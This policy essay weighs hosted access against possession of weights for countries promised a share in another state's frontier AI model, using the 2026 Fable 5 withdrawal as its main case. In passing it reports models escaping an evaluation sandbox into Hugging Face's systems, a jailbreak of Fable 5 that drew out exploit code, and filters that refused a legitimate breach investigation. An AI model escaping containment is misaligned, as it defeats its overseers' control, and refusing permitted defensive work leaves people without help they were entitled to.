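# Hosted Access or Possession of the Weights: What Protects a Country from Being Cut Off from a Shared AI Model

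## Using a model and holding its weights

A state can agree to limit its own work on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day, in return for a promised share in a model that someone else builds. It may commit to keeping its training runs below a certain size, or join a wider agreement with inspections and common rules. The state or company that supplies the model is the provider, and the state promised a share is the beneficiary.

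Proposals of this kind often borrow from nuclear diplomacy. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons renounce them and gain access to civilian nuclear technology. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, sketched a counterpart in which an international agency certifies how each country regulates frontier AI, and only certified countries may import the most advanced AI chips. The inducement is hardware, which the importing country keeps after delivery. Clare, Manning and Dennis, in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, discuss benefits closer to a share in a model. They distinguish sharing resources for building AI from sharing access to finished systems and the money these earn. They point out that a leading state could make such benefits conditional on other states adopting common governance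 rules, but also that some arrangements create dependencies that frontier states can use to influence the recipients.

The promise may have to last a long time. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) models a cap on the computing power that signatories may use to train an AI, and the cap rises once a certain condition holds. Most such proposals are meant to end eventually, because broad restrictions forgo benefits. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) sets no end date, and its restrictions would last until the conditions surrounding AI development are no longer catastrophically dangerous. Governments on every side would probably change several times before then.

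### Why the share must survive a quarrel

While relations are good, the provider has commercial and diplomatic reasons to sell access even without a promise. A promise adds protection only when the provider would rather not keep it, so a share that lapses in a dispute gives a country little more than it would have as an ordinary customer of a friendly provider.

A country could lose access to a model over a dispute that has nothing to do with AI. Leicht observes in *Cut Off* that the Trump administration uses American leverage in one area to get its way in another, for instance by threatening to withhold intelligence to break a deadlock over trade. He expects some administration to use control over frontier models in the same way. That is a commentator's forecast, but the US government has already caused models to be withdrawn. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) recounts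 how an American export directive in June 2026 led Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models worldwide.

A beneficiary is also worse placed than an ordinary customer, because it has given up its own programme. Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost of a cluster of 100,000 AI processors, the working unit of frontier computing in 2026, at three to five billion dollars. Such a cluster needs 130 to 180 megawatts of power, and skilled researchers are scarce. A provider can end a service in days, while power and cooling equipment can take years to arrange. Woodward and Rogoyski grant that a given level of capability quickly becomes cheap, so a determined state can always build a model as capable as last year's. This reduces the harm of being cut off but does not eliminate it, and a state that starts rebuilding may be breaking its own side of the bargain.

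Satellite navigation offers a precedent. For years the United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal, and after it stopped in 2000 it kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe then paid for Galileo despite decades of alliance with Washington, while Russia revived GLONASS and China built BeiDou. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that assurances of access "are never fully credible". That seems a little strong, since governments can also have industrial and military reasons for wanting their own satellites. But the case does show how users who doubt an assurance behave when they are free to build a replacement, and the beneficiary of an AI bargain has signed away all or much of that freedom.

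### Access and possession

A trained model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers adjusted during training. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion of them. At one byte each, they would take up 2.8 terabytes, which fits on a single large hard drive. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model.

Running a trained model to get outputs is called inference. A language model produces its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each new token requires more arithmetic with the weights. A country therefore cannot stockpile inference as it stockpiles oil. It can keep old answers, but answering a new question requires the weights and a machine to run them on.

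Someone has to pay for the hardware that runs the model. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* that training is a huge fixed cost, whereas the cost of inference grows with the number of users in each country. Leicht adds that serving frontier models takes so much computing power that leading developers repeatedly run short and cut back what they offer. A provider may therefore want to ration a beneficiary's use even when the two are on excellent terms.

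Hosted access means using a model that runs on machines someone else controls. The operator is whoever physically runs those machines, which may be the provider or a cloud company working for it. Commercial customers usually send text through an application programming interface (API) and get text back. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) note in *From Models to Services*, a survey of security research on such services, that the provider then controls the model, the software that serves it and the interface. The customer sees only the interface and cannot directly see which model produced the answer.

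Possession means holding a readable copy of the weights that the beneficiary can run without anyone else's consent. An encrypted file on the beneficiary's own disk does not qualify while somebody else has the key, and a data centre on its soil does not qualify if the machines inside keep the weights hidden from the beneficiary. Zhou and colleagues describe private deployments, common in finance, healthcare and government, in which the weights run in an environment that the customer controls or audits. The difference matters because a customer with full control of the machines may be able to copy the weights, while an auditor can only watch somebody else run them.

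A country that holds a model's weights needs resources such as chips, electricity and engineers to run it. Its copy also stays as it was on the day of delivery unless the country can improve it. But the provider cannot switch that copy off. Woodward and Rogoyski write that anyone with enough computing power can run an open-weight model, one whose developer publishes the weights, independently of that developer.

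Providers have good reasons to withhold such a copy. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) describes a range of ways to share a model, from hosted use to full public download, and warns that formal restrictions on access may do little in practice. Its example is Meta's LLaMA language model. In 2023 Meta gave the weights only to academic researchers and others it approved case by case, but within about a week someone leaked them onto a public file-sharing network. Anyone who holds the weights can also train away the safeguards that made the model refuse dangerous requests. Abecassis and colleagues expect security agencies to push against releasing weights as models grow more capable.

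### Four techniques for sharing control

Designers who want something between an ordinary API and a handed-over file have four techniques to draw on.

An enclave is a hardware-protected area of a processor that the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read. Before sending in the key to its weights, the provider can demand an attestation, which is the hardware's signed proof of what software the enclave is running. *DICOMPUTE* (2026), a proposal for spreading AI inference over many operators' machines, cautions that the protection depends on trusting the hardware and carefully handling side channels, which are indirect leaks such as the timing of a calculation.

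Secret sharing splits a key or a file among n holders so that any t of them can rebuild it, but fewer than t holders learn nothing about it. For example, five governments could each hold a piece of a key that any three of them could restore together.

Threshold decryption applies the same idea to opening an encrypted file. Each key holder uses its piece of the key to compute a partial result, and t partial results together are enough to decrypt the file. The key never has to be assembled in one place. *Thetacrypt* (2025), a paper on software for running such schemes, reports that the American standards institute NIST is standardising them.

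Multi-party computation lets several computers jointly run a program on data split into secret shares, without any of them seeing the data. Each computer works on its own shares, and their results are combined to produce the output. *Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives to Support LLM-Scale Applications* (2025) describes how this extends to language models, where large matrix multiplications slow the computation. One early system that Zhou and colleagues cite needed about five minutes per token for a model with 7 billion weights, and Kimi K3 has 400 times as many.

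Engineers built all four mainly to keep secrets, rather than to keep a service running. Zhou and colleagues examined 50 defences for hosted models, ten of which use cryptography or special hardware to protect customers against the provider. A customer can adopt none of the ten unless the provider cooperates. Even an enclave helps a customer only if the provider switches it on and opens it to verification. None of the 50 defences targets the availability and cost of the service, although the sample is not exhaustive and that category mostly covers hostile users who exhaust a service or run up its bills. Still, a beneficiary looking for a guarantee of continued service will find very little in this literature.

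### Consent given once and consent needed continually

Threshold decryption requires the key holders' consent only once. Suppose the provider encrypts a model's weights, gives the encrypted file to the beneficiary and splits the key among five governments, any three of which can together decrypt the file. The beneficiary cannot use the file until three of them agree. After that, it has the weights in readable form and can copy them onto machines with no outside connection. If the governments later change their minds, they cannot stop the model from running, even by destroying their pieces of the key.

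Now suppose that each of the five runs a computation node instead, and that the weights are never assembled in one place. Every token the beneficiary receives then depends on the nodes doing their share of the computation. *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting* (Martic, Leike and colleagues, 2018) describes the strictest version, in which every party must consent to each pass through the model, in both training and inference. A government that wants to refuse can switch off its node without recovering anything from the beneficiary. Whether one refusal stops the model depends on how many nodes the design requires.

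Enclaves are similar in this respect but involve fewer parties. The operator can still cut the power, even though the hardware may well prevent it from reading the weights.

The model runs only while others cooperate, which both protects it from copying and exposes the beneficiary to a cutoff. A beneficiary that leaves the agreement cannot take the model with it, and it loses the model if the others withdraw. Better cryptography does not obviously remove this exposure. It can make the weights harder to steal and divide the power to refuse among more people, but as long as the beneficiary cannot run the model alone, some group of other people can cut it off.

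A party whose consent is needed each time a model runs can also lose that control if another party reconstructs the part it lacks. Martic and colleagues proposed an arrangement that needs less computation than multi-party computation, in which two parties hold different layers of a model and both must take part every time it runs. A single piece of a secret-shared file is uninformative, but a layer of a trained model remains usable, so its holder might be able to train a substitute for the missing layers. That party would then possess a complete working model and no longer need the other's consent. Martic and colleagues tested how difficult this would be by resetting one layer at a time in trained image-recognition and game-playing networks and measuring how much retraining restored the original performance, as a fraction of the original training. The difficulty depended less on the number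 of missing weights than on their type and position. The results are only upper bounds on the retraining needed, since faster methods may exist, and the networks were tiny by present standards.

The table sets the four main arrangements side by side. In all of them the provider normally keeps a readable original of its own.

| Arrangement | Who can read the weights | Who must keep cooperating |
|---|---|---|
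| Ordinary commercial interface | The provider, and possibly the operator it uses | The provider and the operator, for every request |
| Enclave | Nobody at the operator's site, if the hardware protection holds | The operator, and whoever releases the key when the enclave starts |
| Multi-party computation | No single node, though enough nodes acting together could rebuild them | Enough of the nodes, for every output |
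| Readable copy | The beneficiary, and anyone who obtains the copy from it | Nobody, once the beneficiary has the copy |

Most governments that want a share in a frontier model would choose among the rows of this table or combine them. Abecassis and colleagues would prefer that middle-sized powers build a model together, and they count guaranteed access through collective governance among the benefits, so they care most about who governs the machines. Others consider only the last row, possession, a credible guarantee, because any other arrangement ends when the people running it stop cooperating. The opposing view is that several states can operate the infrastructure jointly, on terms that make a cutoff unlikely enough for a beneficiary to rely on the model without ever holding a readable copy.

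## What counts as being cut off

A cutoff is any withdrawal or reduction of promised access that the beneficiary did not agree to. A cap of a million requests a day is not a cutoff if the beneficiary agreed to it, and neither is retiring an old model on a date both sides fixed in advance. Because the definition depends on what the provider promised, a promise of "access to the model" that leaves out speed, permitted uses and later versions would let the provider take away most of the value without breaking the agreement.

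| Form of cutoff | What changes | Who can impose it | Can the beneficiary detect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full denial | The model stops answering | The provider, the operator, or a government with power over either | Yes, at once |
| Exclusion by nationality | The model stops answering citizens of certain countries | The provider, usually because its government demands it | Yes, as soon as an excluded user tries |
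| Throttling | The beneficiary gets fewer or slower answers, or less computation behind each | The provider or the operator | Delays and caps are plain, but less computation per answer shows up only in tests |
| Refusal of certain uses | The model, or a filter around it, blocks some kinds of request | The provider, or a government that sets conditions on it | Yes if the system announces the refusal, often not if it quietly gives a worse answer |
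| Freezing at an old version | The beneficiary's model gets no more updates while other users' models do | The provider, or a government that must license updates | Only if the provider announces updates or other users report them |
| Loss of future models | The provider does not offer the beneficiary its next model | The provider or its government | Only once the beneficiary learns that the model exists |

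A provider can also reduce the quality of answers without announcing it. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, describes a case from the launch of Anthropic's Fable 5. Customers learned from the system card, the technical document that accompanies a new model, that Anthropic would identify requests aimed at developing frontier language models and "limit effectiveness" without notifying the user. After an outcry, the company apologised and promised to make the limits visible. A beneficiary could look for unannounced limits by putting the same test questions to the model every week and comparing the scores. That would probably catch a general decline, but it could miss one confined to a subject the tests leave out, and a determined provider might learn to recognise the tests.

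Refusals can do serious harm even when the provider intends none. In July 2026, as Woodward and Rogoyski recount, OpenAI models under evaluation escaped an environment the company believed was isolated and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. When Hugging Face wanted to use AI to analyse the logs of the breach, commercial interfaces would not process them, so it turned to an open-weight model. Attack logs contain much of the material that safety filters look for, so a filter can easily flag an investigator as an intruder. Hugging Face still had working accounts but could not use them for this urgent task. A state that wants a frontier model for cyber defence could face the same problem, and it would have no grounds for complaint if it had accepted the provider's standard usage rules.

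### A company's choice, a government's order or a fault

A company may restrict a service because it is short of computing power, fears misuse or wants to protect its business. The customer's remedy is then the contract, which can set damages or a notice period. The contract is much less useful when the company's government orders the restriction, because the company may have no lawful way to continue even if it is willing. Woodward and Rogoyski observe that firms' ordinary plans for supplier failure had not covered this risk, since the supplier has not failed and cannot fix the problem.

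Machines moved to the beneficiary's territory may still be within the government's reach. Yasmine Abdillahi, a fellow at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, points out that American export jurisdiction generally applies to the technology and the company, wherever the server is. A broad enough order could therefore cover an American company's data centre in Nairobi. If the provider is a state, it can issue such an order itself, despite having promised access.

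An accidental outage differs from a deliberate cutoff because nobody has decided to withdraw access. But for the first few hours, the beneficiary cannot tell a failed cooling system from a deliberate refusal, and an operator that wants to apply pressure can blame a fault. An agreement could avoid this problem by treating any interruption longer than, say, three days as a cutoff, whatever its cause. The provider would then sometimes be held responsible for an accident, but the beneficiary would not have to prove intent.

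### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share one underlying model. Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme. Researchers at Amazon then found prompts that got past Fable 5's safeguards and led it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. The government learned of their report.

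At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter, which required a licence before any export, re-export or in-country transfer of the models to any foreign person anywhere in the world, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the department had sent the letter.

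Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, late that evening, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*. The government had ordered an exclusion by nationality, but the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so the result was full denial. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said that all its other models would stay available.

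The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the flaw was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports the government's case from David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, who said that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or pull the model, that Anthropic had refused, and that the flaw could make a cyber weapon usable. In *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, the privacy professionals' association IAPP quotes a senior White House official who called the controls "a last resort". Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow and exposed only minor vulnerabilities. It later ran its own tests on other models and found that every one could produce the same exploit demonstration, including its small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7.

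The Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute with the company over military uses of its models, and Rozenshtein notes that the order could look like a continuation of a campaign to punish it. The motive is not clear from the public record.

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter. According to Mayer Brown, it exempted "certain trusted partners" and their foreign employees, along with Anthropic's foreign staff, from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but not for Fable 5. The organisations that regained Mythos 5 at this point were American ones that run or defend critical infrastructure, while foreign partners had to wait.

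Lutnick's letter withdrawing the licence requirement, quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), is dated 30 June. Anthropic announced the lifting that day and restored access to Fable 5 on 1 July. The controls therefore lasted 18 days. The Atlantic Council says the government lifted the suspension on 1 July, while Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, says public access to Fable 5 returned on 30 June. Each seems to have merged the two events.

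The restored model refused more requests than the original had. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding. When Fable 5 blocks a request, the user is notified and the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. A beneficiary promised access on the original terms could call this a small cutoff, though most would presumably accept it to have the service back.

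### Why lawyers called the order new

Commerce had sent letters of this type before. They let the department tell one company, privately and with immediate effect, that it needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. Nvidia received some in 2025 over products bound for China, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls the breadth of the order unprecedented, though it finds nothing new in the use of such a letter.

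Export law traditionally covers things that change hands, such as a chip, a design or a file of source code. It also covers "deemed exports", in which someone releases controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States. But a person using Fable 5 receives only text, never the weights. The Commerce Department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. According to Mayer Brown, the department had never before treated a model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access. Rozenshtein observes that the House would hardly have needed to do so if the law already covered remote access.

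The letter's geographic scope was also odd. It cited a rule about military-intelligence users in particular countries, including China and Russia, but it applied to all foreigners, even those from allied countries.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers whether the Commerce Department might defend itself by arguing that access gradually gives away the technology through distillation, in which someone puts a huge number of questions to a model and trains another model on the answers. The essay responds that the rules on deemed exports exclude object code, the form of a program that machines execute, even though an engineer can laboriously work back from it to the source code. This comparison to software seems fair for an ordinary customer but weaker for a rival laboratory that sends millions of queries.

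Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the directive struck down. The controls were gone a week later. Anthropic had obeyed the directive within hours, and for as long as it did, the legally doubtful order worked as well as a sound one.

Lawyers have fewer doubts about applying export controls to weights than to hosted access. Rozenshtein calls weights the cleanest fit for export control because they are the technology itself. A government therefore has firmer legal ground to block the delivery of a copy, if it acts before delivery, than to stop a provider from serving answers.

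### What users lost, and how other countries reacted

Fable 5 had been public for three days, and Abdillahi notes that few institutions had come to depend on it. But Woodward and Rogoyski report that firms which had already built the models into their production work were cut off mid-task, without warning and usually without a contractual remedy. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) singles out software that automatically adopts the latest model, through which a firm could come to depend on Fable 5 without deciding to. Since Anthropic's other models kept running, most users lost only the difference between Fable 5 and its predecessor. That difference mattered more to people defending computer systems, and nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the White House to lift the restrictions. The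 think tank CEPA argued that a measure meant to stop attackers had hurt defenders.

The French president, Emmanuel Macron, warned that European governments could not build on models that might become unavailable overnight. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on the sidelines of the G7 summit at Evian. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the London defence institute RUSI, says that European leaders' talks there with Trump and the AI companies were inconclusive and did not address the directive. The paper predicts that the episode will strengthen the push for European models.

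India had less to lose because it had not yet received the most powerful version. The Indian Express' *Why US has barred foreigners from accessing Anthropic's Mythos and Fable* reports that Anthropic had been discussing an earlier restricted model, Mythos Preview, with a few Indian entities but had not shared it. The newspaper asked what AI is worth to a country if another government can order its access ended.

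Abdillahi, writing for the Atlantic Council, says African governments learned of the order from the news on the Monday, like everyone else. She recommends that they negotiate over access as a bloc, because building their own capacity could take five to ten years. She thinks switching to Chinese suppliers would only replace one foreign dependency with another.

IAPP's *The Anthropic episode* disputes the common European view that Washington deliberately cut off its allies. The models were as unavailable in the United States as in France or Japan, and the order probably applied to foreigners because export control was the only legal tool immediately available. This interpretation seems to fit the public evidence better. It offers limited reassurance to a foreign beneficiary, however, because the government still cut off its allies, apparently without intending to.

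The Fable 5 case shows that a government can have a frontier model withdrawn worldwide within hours, without published criteria or an exception for allies. A single case cannot show how often this will happen. It also does not test the kind of promise a beneficiary would hold. The foreign users of Fable 5 were customers, and no known treaty protected their access, so it remains unclear whether a treaty would have stopped the government. The cutoff lasted eighteen days, which is too short to show how much a long one would harm a country that had rebuilt its ministries or hospitals around a model.

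It is unclear whether the quick reversal shows that the harm from a cutoff forces governments to back down. Much of the harm this time fell on American users and an American company, because Anthropic could not tell its users apart by nationality. A provider that could verify nationality would have kept its domestic customers. Only foreigners would have lost access, and fewer people in Washington would have complained on their behalf. The exemption of 26 June, which restored access to American organisations first, is some evidence for this.

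### The limits on GPT-5.6

OpenAI announced its GPT-5.6 models on the day of that exemption but held back their general release. It said it was starting with a small group of trusted partners at the government's request, and that it had told the government of their participation. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* puts the number of partners at around 20 organisations. The administration was to approve customers case by case, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026), which draws on a report of what OpenAI's chief executive told his staff.

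No order required OpenAI to defer the public rollout of GPT‑5.6. An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary arrangement under which developers can offer the government a new model up to 30 days before trusted partners receive it (CNA, *OpenAI defers public rollout of GPT‑5.6*). Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI described its limits as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's case. HSF Kramer doubts how voluntary such a review can be after what had just happened to Anthropic. OpenAI said that the process should not become the long-term default, and that it keeps the best tools from users and global partners who need them.

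Nobody lost a model they were already using, so a promise that covered only existing models would not have been broken. A beneficiary with a right to the provider's best model would have had a stronger complaint, but only if its agreement specified when that right began. If the right began at general release, the provider could give its own government and a few chosen firms a better model weeks or months earlier without breaching the agreement. The beneficiary might not even know it was waiting, because although OpenAI announced its preview publicly, a provider that shared a new model only with its own government would not need to announce it.

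## What makes a promise of access credible

An agreement can define a cutoff precisely and still leave the beneficiary unsure whether the provider will keep its word. A promise is credible if the promisor will still want to keep it, or will be unable to break it, when breaking it becomes tempting. Sincerity at signing is not enough, because the temptation comes later, when a different government may be in power.

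In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling described a kidnapper who loses his nerve and wants to release his victim, but fears that the victim will identify him to the police. The victim promises to keep quiet and means it, but once he is free he will have little reason to keep his promise. Schelling suggested that the victim could make the promise believable by confessing to something shameful, or doing something shameful in front of the kidnapper, who could then expose him if he talked. Schelling also observed that the law gives companies a right to be sued. This right helps them borrow, because few people would lend money to a company they could never take to court.

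Oliver Williamson applied the idea to trade between firms in *Credible Commitments* (1983). A hostage here is something valuable that a party loses if it breaks its promise. A supplier that builds a specialised factory to serve one customer has given a hostage, because the factory is worth much less if the relationship ends. Williamson also warned that a holder who wants the hostage for itself may invent a grievance to keep it, so the best hostage is worth a lot to the giver and little to the holder.

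### Being able to cut off and wanting to

Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman showed in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019) how states that control the hubs of global networks can coerce everyone who depends on those networks. Their examples were financial messaging and internet infrastructure. A state that controls a hub can shut an adversary out, which they call the chokepoint effect, or watch what passes through, which they call the panopticon effect. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that a handful of frontier AI products and the cloud services behind them form the same kind of hub.

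A position of this kind gives a state the ability to cut others off, but the state may not want to, and may hardly use that ability for decades. A beneficiary can therefore seek protection in two ways. It can try to remove the provider's ability, by obtaining the weights or by spreading control over the machines among several parties, or it can make a cutoff so damaging to the provider's own interests that the provider will rarely want one.

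### An illustrative model

A small model shows how the second approach works. Its numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones.

Let g be what the provider would gain from a cutoff and c what it would lose. The provider cuts off access when g exceeds c. Nobody knows g in advance, because it depends on future quarrels, so suppose it is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100. If c is 70, the provider cuts off access whenever g is between 70 and 100, so the chance of a cutoff, π, is 0.3.

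The beneficiary gets 100 if its access continues. It loses 60 if the provider cuts it off, since it has given up its own programme and rebuilt its institutions around somebody else's model. If it stays out of the agreement, it gets 40. It should therefore join if

100(1 − π) − 60π ≥ 40,

which simplifies to π ≤ 0.375. At π = 0.3 the beneficiary can expect 52 on average, so it joins, though without much margin. Now suppose the provider puts up a hostage worth 15. A cutoff then costs it 85, π falls to 0.15, and the beneficiary can expect 76.

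| Provider's cost of a cutoff (c) | Chance of a cutoff (π) | What the beneficiary can expect | Does it join? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 0.45 | 28 | No |
| 62.5 | 0.375 | 40 | Only just |
| 70 | 0.30 | 52 | Yes |
| 85 (70 plus a hostage worth 15) | 0.15 | 76 | Yes |

A provider that expects to keep its promise loses little by giving the hostage. It loses the 15 only if it cuts off access anyway, and it forgoes some cutoffs that would have brought it a small net gain. Together these losses come to about 3.4 on average, while the beneficiary gains 24. If both sides measure their gains in the same money, the beneficiary could pay the provider to give the hostage and both would be better off.

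The model treats π as the chance of a cutoff over the whole life of the agreement, but the provider might face a new temptation every year. A yearly chance of 0.15 would then add up to roughly an 80 per cent chance of at least one cutoff in ten years. The model also caps g at 100, but a government that feared a war, or believed an AI model was dangerous, might accept almost any loss.

A provider can also gain from merely threatening a cutoff. Woodward and Rogoyski expect producing states to attach conditions to continued access, such as limits on cooperation with China, and they note that the United Arab Emirates accepted such terms in its AI partnership with the United States. Such a case would appear in the model as no cutoff, although the beneficiary has made concessions to avoid one.

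The model's most serious simplification is to treat the provider as a single actor, when the company and its government can each stop the service. Suppose the chance that the company cuts off access is 0.1 and the chance that its government does is 0.3, independently. The chance that at least one of them does is then 0.37, barely under the limit. Even if a perfect contract reduced the company's chance to zero, the government's 0.3 would remain. The effect of any device meant to raise c therefore depends on whether it raises c for the company, the government, or both.

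### Contracts and published criteria

A contract with damages or a notice period makes it more expensive for the company to cut off access. Woodward and Rogoyski advise customers to seek notice and transition terms "where these can be obtained", which suggests that customers often can't get them. A beneficiary could also ask for a contract that makes the company pay whatever the reason for the cutoff, which would in effect insure the beneficiary against orders from Washington or Beijing. The company would presumably charge a lot for this, but it would also have a strong reason to argue against such an order.

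A contract with a company does not directly penalize the government for cutting off access. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the Trump administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. A developer in that position cannot promise a foreign state much about its next model. A promise from the government itself would address this, but Schelling's remark about being sued applies in reverse, because a beneficiary would struggle to sue the provider's government in that government's own courts, and an international tribunal has no means of switching a model back on.

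Published criteria for restricting access are aimed at the producing state's government. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that dependent states negotiate assurances like those for supplies of energy and defence equipment, with published grounds for restriction, prior consultation, exceptions for allies and remedies. They also want producing states to include continuity guarantees in the packages of chips, cloud services and models they export.

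Criteria for cutting off access make a wrongful cutoff easier to recognise, which gives allies, courts and the government's own officials something definite to object to. The government keeps its power to cut off access, but that power becomes harder to use wrongly. The effect depends largely on how the criteria are drafted. A list of permitted grounds that includes "national security" without defining it would rule out very little, because officials could fit most disputes under it. A duty to consult allies for ten days before acting would be harder to evade, but the government would probably insist on an exception for emergencies.

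American practice in 2026 fell short of this. The White House ran a "trusted partner" programme for companies that wanted the most advanced models before their public release. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described membership as highly sought after in corporate America and reported confusion about how the programme worked. If American companies were unsure of the rules, a foreign ministry would have found it very hard to show that the government had broken them.

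### Reputation and lost revenue

Reputation can restrain both the company and the government, since each wants others to sign agreements with it in future. Woodward and Rogoyski write, "Coercion invites exit, and repeated coercion accelerates it." But a beneficiary that has closed its own programme cannot leave quickly, so the punishment has to come mainly from other countries refusing to join. Those countries may disagree about who was at fault. A president near the end of a term may also care little about agreements that a successor will want to sign.

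When a country is cut off, the company loses the revenue. Woodward and Rogoyski observe that American developers earn a growing share of their income abroad, which gives them a commercial reason not to withdraw, though the June 2026 order overrode it. Leicht doubts that buyers have much power even over the companies. Microsoft wanted every market it could get because selling one more software licence cost it almost nothing, but a developer short of computing power can sell the tokens it withholds from one country to customers in another. It may lose goodwill and a foothold in the market, but much less income than the contract was worth.

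*How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, suggests further ways to raise the cost of a cutoff. One is to use more AI, because a large customer is costlier to lose. But heavy use also seems to increase the damage a cutoff does to the customer, and therefore the value of threatening one. In the model, both c and g would rise, so π could move either way.

The essay also proposes that middle powers invest billions or even trillions in the leading AI companies, once they go public, in return for guarantees of access. Large shareholders can influence a company. But the American government could freeze shares in an American company during a dispute, so the investment would also give it leverage over the investing country.

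### Data-centre sites and energy in return for access

Leicht's proposal, often called compute-for-access, is the most developed attempt to make the company put up something it would lose by breaking its promise. An allied country offers American firms good terms for building data centres on its territory, with subsidised electricity or a direct supply of power. In return, the firms guarantee by contract that they will always provide frontier capabilities. If they break the contract, the country cuts off the power, leaving their expensive data centres idle. If the US government tries to restrict access, American companies with money at stake abroad will lobby against it.

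In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Leicht said the host country should ask for access parity, meaning that any model on sale in the American market also goes on sale in the host's market. He thinks a developer would probably accept this from a country that could get a gigawatt of capacity running within one to two years, because developers urgently want computing power and would like to reduce their exposure to local opposition to data centres in the United States. He said that none of the existing deals contained such a guarantee yet. The Emirates had to work hard just to get the chips, and the negotiations over a large site in Norway took place before the worry about access became acute.

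The hostage would be large, since Woodward and Rogoyski put the capital cost of a one-gigawatt AI data centre at close to forty billion dollars. Scarce computing power weakens a country as a buyer but strengthens it as a host, because a developer that is already turning customers away would find it very hard to replace a lost gigawatt. If the penalty is cutting off the site's electricity, the site also comes close to Williamson's ideal, since machines without power are of little use to the host. If the host could instead seize the chips and run its own models on them, the developer would have reason to fear that the host would invent a grievance in order to take them.

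But the owner of the data centre may not be the party promising access. OpenAI partly withdrew from the Norwegian project, and Microsoft took over the construction. If a cloud company owns the building and a separate developer guarantees access to the model, switching off the power punishes the cloud company for the developer's breach. The contract would have to link the two companies' obligations. The data centre also loses value as a hostage as faster chips appear, so a forty-billion-dollar site may be worth far less five years later unless the firms keep investing in it.

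Leicht prefers that countries deal with developers rather than with other governments, because governments link unrelated disputes. For example, in December 2025 Washington brought food-safety standards into negotiations over its technology agreement with Britain. But companies can be volatile partners too, at least before they have invested in infrastructure. In the same case, OpenAI went back on its part of the data-centre plan, citing copyright and energy prices.

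The harder problem is that the assets put at risk to back the promise do not belong to the US government. Leicht answers that officials often need only a small push to grant an ally an exception, and that several companies with contracts at risk would provide it. His interviewer, Tom Reed, objected that developers would be powerless in the situations where access matters most. Leicht largely accepted this for security emergencies, but access parity is meant to stop an economic divergence, in which American firms can buy a model that foreign firms cannot. He reasoned that if a model is safe enough to sell to every American business without close checks, the security case against selling it to an ally must be weak.

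Because parity compares one market with another, the withdrawal of Fable 5 from all users would not have breached it. Protection against that kind of event would require an absolute guarantee, which a developer would be less willing to give. For restricted models such as Mythos 5, Leicht thinks that data centres would help only a little and that allied governments and firms would mainly have to meet American security standards, including on ties to China.

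Compute-for-access therefore binds the company quite well in commercial disputes, but it binds the government only indirectly. Leicht does not claim more for it. He said a country that wanted certainty would need its own frontier model, which he guessed might cost a coalition of middle powers $500 billion over four years. A country that benefits from an AI bargain has agreed not to build one.

### What satellite navigation shows about a unilateral promise

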